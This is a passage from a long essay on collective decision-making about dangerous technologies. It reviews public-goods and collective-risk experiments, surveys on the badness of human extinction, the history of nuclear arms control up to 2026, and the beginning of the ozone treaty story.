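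Hauser and colleagues attribute this change to "conditional cooperators", people who will make a sacrifice for later players if they expect others to do the same. Without a vote, such a person may reasonably suspect that one greedy player will make the sacrifice pointless. The game therefore contains two of the three kinds of failure. People who took 20 units knew the consequences and preferred the money, which is a failure of values. The conditional cooperators had good values but could not rely on one another. The vote removed their worry and overruled the greedy players, though it did not change the greedy players' values.

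Voting worked only when it bound everyone. In a third version, three players had to accept the median of their own proposals, while the other two took what they liked without knowing the result. Over all generations, 32% of pools survived under this partial vote, compared with 6% without a vote and 100% with a full vote binding all five players. If the three voters take 10 units each, 20 units remain within the limit, and one free player can take them all. When the researchers simulated 15 generations from their players' actual choices, 1.5% of pools survived under the partial vote and 84% under the full vote. They compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that left many countries free to emit as they pleased.

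Hauser and colleagues also made restraint harder, by lowering the limit to 40 or 30 units or by making a next generation less likely. Between 71% and 94% of pools still survived under the full vote, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of numbers. It does depend on the players, because three people who want 20 units can outvote two who want 10, and a population of selfish people would empty every pool even with a vote. Jonas worried that people who do not yet exist cannot vote. Later generations in this game had no vote either, and they did well only because most of the living players cared about them.

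Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 prominent experiments, including the one in *Cooperating with the future*. FORRT's entry on that study, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the repeat as successful. Camerer and colleagues estimated that real effects averaged 71% of the size originally reported, so the exact percentages in any single study deserve some caution.

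Other researchers have changed the rules in ways that real societies might. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports a laboratory version in which groups seldom provided enough for their successors when members simply chose for themselves. Letting members punish others in their own generation helped only partly. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which players had a 50% chance of being in the next generation themselves. This made them more considerate, except when they heard recorded chatter, which the researchers think made the group seem larger and each player's stake in the future smaller.

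Hauser and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory and found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy policy. This is weak support because the index also includes energy security and affordability, and the correlation is weaker for its environmental part alone. The researchers warn that the comparison cannot show that democracy caused the higher scores. A national election is also quite unlike the median vote, since a country's voters cannot bind its neighbours.

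### The collective-risk dilemma

In the intergenerational game, the people who empty the pool never suffer for it. Manfred Milinski and colleagues had earlier devised the collective-risk dilemma (2008), in which players face the consequences of their own group's failure. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), a later experiment based on that game, describes the original rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have not paid in; otherwise, they risk losing that money too. The risk was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

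If every player pays a fair share of the target, €20, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target also paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, but the groups facing a 10% risk had no financial reason to reach it, so their failure is poor evidence of bad judgment.

Only about half of the groups facing a 90% risk succeeded, even though their members knew the rules and the odds and all stood to lose. When a group is exactly one fair share short, the player who supplies it ends up €16 better off on average than if he had kept his money. But every player would prefer somebody else to fill the gap, and one who expects the others to fail has no reason to pay. The failure of these groups was close to a pure failure to cooperate, with hardly any ignorance or bad values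 involved.

Talking can help groups reach the target, even when promises aren't binding. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe an unequal version of the game. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players pay the maximum and let the other three pay nothing. Without communication, the players who had paid nothing went on paying much less than the others in later rounds. When everyone could announce how much they intended to pay, those players offered to make up some of the difference, the others believed them, and far more groups reached the target.

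*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a similar benefit when players could tell one another how they felt and how they expected the game to go, even in culturally mixed groups. The messages worked by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the fund fell behind, and had no effect on the real free riders. Negotiators may therefore achieve more by encouraging willing governments than by trying to persuade the most reluctant ones.

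### Uncertainty about the threshold

Milinski's players knew exactly how much was enough, but governments rarely do. Nobody knows how much warming would destabilize an ice sheet, how far a fish stock can shrink before it collapses, or how much use of an antibiotic will make it useless.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Each chip bought paid every group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

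When the threshold was fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups succeeded. Barrett and Dannenberg then told 20 groups only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 and would be picked at random after they had bought their chips. All 20 suffered the loss. On average, they had pledged more than 150 chips per group but bought fewer than 80.

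The students had reason to act as they did. Suppose a group has agreed to buy 200 chips, enough to be safe wherever the threshold lies, and one member considers leaving out one expensive chip. She saves €1. The chance of catastrophe rises by one percentage point, which costs her €0.15 on average, and she forgoes the €0.05 that the chip would have paid her. She is €0.80 better off, although the group loses €2 to save her €1. If everyone reasons like this, the agreement breaks down. If the threshold were known to be 150 and the group had promised exactly 150 chips, leaving one out would cost her more than €15, so she would buy it.

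The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds span a range of *w* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/*w*, so it is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the person who buys it. This exceeds its €1 price when *w* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ten groups for each of five ranges.

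| Possible thresholds | Value of one more expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the theory predicted. The figures in the top and bottom rows match those from 2012 and presumably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows. Students kept their pledges only when doing so was in their interest.

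Here ignorance causes a failure to cooperate. The students knew that a catastrophe was possible, how bad it would be and how to prevent it for certain, so a general warning would not have helped. They lacked information precise enough to give each of them a selfish reason to contribute. A binding vote on how many chips everyone must buy ought to help, because even a selfish student would vote for 20 each, which leaves every member with €30, over none, which leaves €16. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test such a vote. For real treaties they recommend changing the incentives directly, for instance with trade restrictions on countries that stay out.

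Scientists might also narrow the range before it is too late. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether this would help with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in 40 groups of six playing a ten-round game like Milinski's. Some groups knew that they needed $120, and the others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. At the start of the sixth round, a third of the groups given only a range received an unexpected warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and another third that it was between $108 and $132.

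The wide warning did not restore cooperation. The narrow one raised contributions and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. The researchers had thought beforehand that a warning might come too late, because cooperation could collapse in the early rounds and leave too little time to recover. That would be a small version of the Collingridge dilemma, since the information that would make people act comes when acting is already harder. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that people do more about an uncertain threshold than about a danger with no threshold, so a vague warning still has some value.

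All of these games told players the odds, which real governments often do not know. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reviews experiments that withheld the odds. Some found that groups did worse without knowing the odds, and others found no clear difference.

### Judgments about human extinction

In all of these games, the experimenters set how much players lose in a disaster. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge for themselves how bad a disaster would be, and writers such as Ord think most people underestimate how bad extinction would be.

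Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes in which there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe kills 80% of humanity, or a catastrophe kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks these in the same order, so the question is which step is worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Parfit, whose own version had 99% of people dying in the middle case, thought the final step was worse because only extinction destroys humanity's entire future.

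Most people disagreed with him. Only 23% of the British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the final step was worse. Schubert and colleagues then gave other participants different versions, and the results below are also for those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
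| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

About 1,250 people took part in Britain and 855 in the United States. In a small sample of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% chose the final step without prompting.

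The 23% does not prove that participants had bad values. Killing the first 80% of humanity causes four times as many deaths as killing the remaining 20%, so anyone who counts only the people killed will think the first step is worse. Schubert and colleagues believe that participants focused on the victims and overlooked the long term. The reminder, only a few sentences long, roughly doubled the figure in both countries. This supports their explanation and suggests that many people had not thought of Parfit's consideration, rather than having rejected it.

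The reminder was one-sided, however. Participants read that survivors could have a long future, but not that it might be miserable, and none of the five versions described a bad future. Even with the reminder, about half of the British participants and most of the Americans thought the first step was worse. Some of them probably care more about living people than about possible ones, which is a respectable position in moral philosophy.

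Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked what people would do about the risk of extinction. In five studies in the United States and China, about two-thirds or more of the participants asked said extinction within the next century would be bad. The median estimate of its likelihood was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. Of the Americans asked, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Ignorance of the danger therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to reducing it.

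Participants' priorities depended heavily on how Coleman and colleagues asked the question. In one sample, 63% of Americans agreed with a standalone statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's "very highest priority". In another, participants ranked it against seven other aims, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. When asked how likely extinction would have to be before reducing the risk should be the top priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant 40%.

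Two attempts to change these priorities failed. In one, half of the 1,000 American participants first considered a risk to a single city of a million people. This cut the chance of extinction that the median participant required from 20% to 9.5%, but had no clear effect on how participants would divide resources between extinction and ordinary problems. In the other, half of the 568 American participants completed ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. The training did not change their priorities either, and afterwards they thought extinction less likely than the untrained half did.

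Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, or may rest on moral concerns that they did not measure, such as a duty to people who are suffering now. A short prompt or lesson is also no substitute for days of discussion in a citizens' assembly. The argument about technology doesn't require the public to rank extinction first, since a society can ban a weapon while spending far more on its hospitals. But a low ranking does affect how large a sacrifice politicians can ask for.

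### From small groups to states

The stakes in these games were tiny. A restrained player in the intergenerational game gave up 50 cents. Hauser and colleagues reply that people behave about as generously in similar online games as in laboratory games that pay roughly ten times as much. This suggests that raising the stakes from $1 to $10 would change little, but researchers cannot run an experiment in which people must give up an industry or an army.

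Voluntary restraint also becomes less promising as groups grow. Milinski told Inter Press Service that "as groups get larger, cooperation goes down", and the intergenerational game suggests one reason. Players without a vote took an average of 11.5 units each, when the pool could bear only 10 each. A group of five sometimes happens to have only considerate members, but a group of two hundred drawn from the same people would almost certainly take too much. If most people are willing to hold back, a binding vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, because the middle proposal in a large group is nearly sure to come from that majority.

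States also differ from players in ways unrelated to scale. A negotiator answers to a government, which answers to voters, industries or generals. In most of these games, the players were equals who accepted the rules and agreed on the facts. Governments disagree about who caused a problem and who can afford to solve it, and they can pay experts to dispute the evidence. But governments also have advantages that many of the games withheld, including long acquaintance, reputations to protect and the ability to reward or punish one another. Failures under the easier conditions of the laboratory therefore do not prove that governments would do worse, let alone that they cannot cooperate. The successes with known thresholds and full votes also count against the view that people are simply too short-sighted.

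By the four tests, these games leave out most of what a society has to do for itself. The experimenters announced the danger, so nobody had to notice it. In the intergenerational game, players submitted numbers without discussing what they owed their successors, and a computer enforced the result. The games show how much a binding decision can achieve, but they give no evidence that a group would create one over the objections of those who stand to lose by it. The two players who wanted 20 units had to accept the result of the vote, whereas a government that wants to keep a weapon can decline to sign the treaty.

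## Nuclear weapons: the plan for international control and what followed

Scientists began warning of a nuclear arms race before the first nuclear test in 1945. In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt and urged both to open talks with the Soviet Union. In December 1946, a United Nations commission voted on a plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, and the Soviet Union abstained.

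### The Franck Report

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In June 1945, seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory sent the government a report on what would happen after the war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning.

The Franck Report predicted that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because physicists everywhere already knew the basic facts. It argued that the country could not buy up all the uranium, and that a larger arsenal would not save its cities from a surprise attack. Without an agreement, it warned, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949,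 four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

The committee thought a surprise attack with the bomb would ruin the chance of an agreement, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. The committee argued that even people who expected no agreement should want to wait, since waiting would prolong the American lead.

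The Franck Report argued mostly from prudence, but it also made a moral argument. It called the bomb an indiscriminate means of destroying civilian life and compared it with poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled but was not using in the war. Franck and his colleagues doubted that Americans would approve of the bomb if they understood its effects.

Americans had no chance to say so, because the report was secret and existed in only six copies. A censor also inked out one sentence and softened another that had warned against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone". A few days later, four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The Chicago scientists had no power to make the decision. President Harry Truman and a small circle of officials made it, and the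 people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki bore the consequences.

### The plan for international ownership

The argument became public after the war. Early in 1946 the State Department asked a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Oppenheimer, the board's physicist, supplied the main idea. The board produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, led the committee that oversaw the board.

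The board thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The board therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every mine, refinery and factory that could contribute to a weapon. Any national plant of this kind would be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. Countries could run harmless reactors themselves, on "denatured" fuel that supposedly nobody could turn into a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that no such fuel is technically possible.

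The plan also included safeguards in case it collapsed. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a decisive lead if governments seized them. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, and could keep making bombs until the Authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that its members had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the Authority but left mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. He also insisted that punishment for violators be certain and that no permanent member of the UN Security Council be able to veto it. Lilienthal's board had left out penalties to avoid suggesting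 that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. The plan also kept the veto.

Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States kept its bombs, and the Americans could withdraw after the survey having given up very little. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy the only atomic bombs in the world before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American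 ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10-0 for Baruch's position, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported the vote as an American triumph and the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But the vote was not binding. It only sent a report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan failed within weeks.

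### Why the plan failed

The two sides were much further apart than Kihss's report suggests. A Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policy without outside control. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The American administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes.

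Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Two of these causes could obstruct almost any arms agreement. When countries disarm in stages, each stage favours one side, and the sides may disagree about which. Inspection is also difficult, because inspectors who saw enough to reassure the United States would also have seen enough to expose Soviet defences.

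Other causes were specific to the period. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Their ignorance of Soviet capabilities made cooperation less likely, because an official who believed the Chicago scientists' forecast that the monopoly would last only three or four years would have had more reason to compromise.

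It is less clear that Stalin faced a collective action problem. He apparently feared neither the bomb nor an arms race. Even in a world without bombs, the United States would still have had the engineers and knowledge to build them first if the agreement broke down. He may have preferred an arms race to an agreement that kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. No world authority could impose the plan on him, so better drafting would hardly have helped. However, historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from the outcome of a single case.

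This was a far more open debate than the one in 1945. Scientists formed campaign groups, newspapers printed the rival plans, and delegates from a dozen countries argued about them. But openness also gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb. In August 1945 the American government had published an official account of how it made the bomb, partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

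### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 raised the question of whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The US Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October. They heard from a State Department official, an intelligence officer and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among others, and all eight opposed a programme to build the bomb.

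They had technical doubts, but their main objection was moral. A weapon with no upper limit to its power could not be aimed only at military targets. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes six members, who wrote that using it "would involve a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians". Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light".

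Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb, while the majority wanted it to hold back whatever others did. The majority argued that if the Soviet Union built one, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. If that was right, the United States could hold back alone with little loss of security, and there was no collective action problem to solve.

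The commissioners told Truman in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the matter themselves. They were divided, and the military and influential members of Congress wanted the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for a few minutes, asked whether the Russians could build it, was told they could, and ordered the American government to continue the work.

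Almost all of this had taken place among people with security clearances. There was little public argument until Truman announced his decision. The Federation of American Scientists then wrote that no weapon could give a nation security, and Senator Brien McMahon called for a major new peace effort. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. The best evidence on the other side comes from the memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a serious objection to the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, but a much weaker one to the majority's case, which did not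 depend on Soviet goodwill.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments had more success with narrower agreements. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Over the next few years researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth, thousands of scientists signed petitions against testing, and parents marched. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

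The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors there. Underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, and the negotiators left them out of the ban when they could not agree on inspections. This allowed the arms race to continue with underground tests. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980.

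In the same year, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the prospect of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Most members promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections of their nuclear plants. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five members that already had the weapons in 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, then joined in 1991.

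It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the treaty. Kennedy was promoting a test ban when he made his forecast, and many countries never wanted a bomb. The United States promised to defend some that might have built one, such as West Germany and Japan, and put pressure on others, such as South Korea and Taiwan. But a government considering a bomb also had to think about whether its neighbours would build one, and inspections gave it some assurance that they were not. A binding rule helped the conditional cooperators in the intergenerational game in the same way.

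Arsenals also shrank by an estimated 83%, from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). Most of the cuts came in the 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and neither side needed so many weapons, although officials often credit recent treaties. Some of the fastest cuts were made without a treaty. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, and relied on the other to do the same.

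No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many people attribute this to deterrence, the fear of retaliation. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States also did not use nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, as in Vietnam in the 1960s and Iraq in 1991. She explained this restraint partly by a shared belief that using such weapons is wrong. In her account, campaigners and non-nuclear states spread this belief, and American leaders first treated it as a political constraint and later came to share it.

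### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Much of this has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Shortly beforehand, Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, wrote that the two countries had been under such limits since 1972, and that they could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September.

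China says its arsenal is too small for such talks. SIPRI estimates that China has around 620 warheads and that its arsenal is growing faster than any other, while Russia has 4,400 usable warheads and the United States 3,700. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745.

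The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members cannot agree on what to do next. They review it about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. On 22 May 2026, the third review conference in a row ended without one. The main obstacle was a sentence barring Iran from ever seeking nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on the sentence and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

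The 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional dispute, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that the meetings should stop focusing on such issues. That would make it easier to agree on a final document, but states that renounced nuclear weapons would still resent the five recognized nuclear powers for modernizing their arsenals.

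In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration contained no promise to cut arsenals and no date for the dialogue it mentioned, and President Vladimir Putin said that it would not force anyone to comply (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Reuters, 2026).

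### Two near misses

An optimist can still argue that humanity is less reckless than the comparison with an adolescent suggests, because more than eighty years have passed without a nuclear war.

The Cold War nearly became a nuclear war on several occasions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted and had lost contact with Moscow. One crew member later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

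On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and noted that ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames. Petrov later said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would probably have passed the warning on as real. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how near this came to war.

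A pessimist can point out that avoiding catastrophe depended on who was on duty, and an optimist that the system allowed a person to stop a mistake both times. No society made a decision in either case. Arkhipov and Petrov used their own judgment, in secret, and the public learned of both events years later.

### What eighty years of survival can show

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year. The table shows how likely 81 years without one would be, and how likely a nuclear war would be in the next hundred years.

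| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record counts strongly against a yearly risk of 5%. It does little to separate 0.1% from 1%, since peace so far is only about twice as likely under the lower figure. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now favor the lower one by about two to one. Yet a risk of 1% a year would make a nuclear war in the next century more likely than not. Ord uses the same method to estimate natural risks, but he had 2,000 centuries of evidence, and the nuclear record covers less than one.

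Another difficulty is that if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive to check the record will find no nuclear war in it, however dangerous the weapons are. Some people conclude that the record is then no evidence at all about the danger.

Survival can be evidence even for someone who could not have observed anything else, although philosophers disagree about how to weigh it. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who is still alive after all fifty marksmen in a firing squad have fired. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. In any case, most imaginable nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them. The fact that only survivors can examine the record weakens the evidence somewhat, but less than the shortness of the record does.

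Even if the risk of nuclear war was in fact low, that would not prove that humanity handled the weapons competently. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that could be made from glass and a battery. Real bombs are harder to make because enriching uranium happens to be difficult, which nobody chose. Years without a nuclear catastrophe could result from this kind of luck as well as from good judgment.

### Changes that do not depend on luck

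The better reply is that people not only avoided war but also took steps that luck alone would not have produced. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1963, and the radioactive carbon that testing had added to the air began to decline. Inspectors checked that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line for their leaders to communicate quickly, which suggests that they had learned from a close call.

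Tannenwald's evidence also comes from records of what officials said to one another. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on nuclear weapons would somehow have to be destroyed because it got in the way of their plans, which suggests that the taboo was constraining them.

The public may not fully share the taboo. In a 2017 study, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran, and a majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians if it saved some 20,000 American soldiers. The taboo may be stronger among people who would have to order a strike than among people answering a survey. Still, the Chicago scientists were probably too hopeful about what the public would refuse to support.

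The evidence of changed behaviour is good enough to reject the view that humanity survived by luck alone. It shows that treaties and norms made nuclear war less likely, though the remaining risk could be far too high.

### The four tests

Bohr and the Chicago scientists foresaw the main danger, an arms race, before any bomb had exploded, and Bohr warned Roosevelt and Churchill about it. The weapons' side effects became public issues later, fallout only after it had harmed people and nuclear winter only after governments had built tens of thousands of warheads.

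Moral argument about nuclear weapons was only sometimes public. The decisions to use the atomic bomb and to build the hydrogen bomb were made in secret, although the advisers' moral reasoning in 1949 was more explicit than anything in the UN debates. International control and nuclear testing were debated publicly. The campaign against testing came closest to collective ethical decision-making, because it included people who were breathing the fallout.

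Governments have made binding agreements to limit nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. Until February 2026, another agreement limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia could deploy. None of these agreements banned nuclear weapons entirely. A 2017 treaty does so on moral grounds, and more than 70 states have joined it, but it does not bind any of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons because none of them has joined.

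The three original signatories of the test ban have kept it for over sixty years, partly because cheating would be easy to detect. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build a bomb, with exceptions such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The promise to pursue disarmament has the worst record. It has no deadline or penalty, and the countries that made it would have to give something up to keep it.

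## The ozone layer: a treaty that worked

The ozone treaty is the strongest case against the claim that societies decide badly about technology. The ozone layer is a band of gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. For much of the twentieth century, people damaged it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Governments agreed in a 1987 treaty to limit CFCs, and later agreed to abolish them. The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

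### From a warning to a treaty

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. It was based almost entirely on theory, and nobody had yet measured any loss. CFCs were popular because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the chemicals would drift upwards until ultraviolet light split off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions and comes out unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

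The United States used almost half of the world's CFCs at the time. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them. Sweden, Norway and Canada also restricted them. But CFCs were still legal in refrigerators and foam and as solvents, and these uses kept growing. The forecasts also became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer eventually, but by 1984 it expected a loss of only 2% to 4%.

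In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists did not have firm proof that CFCs had caused it until after the negotiators had finished.

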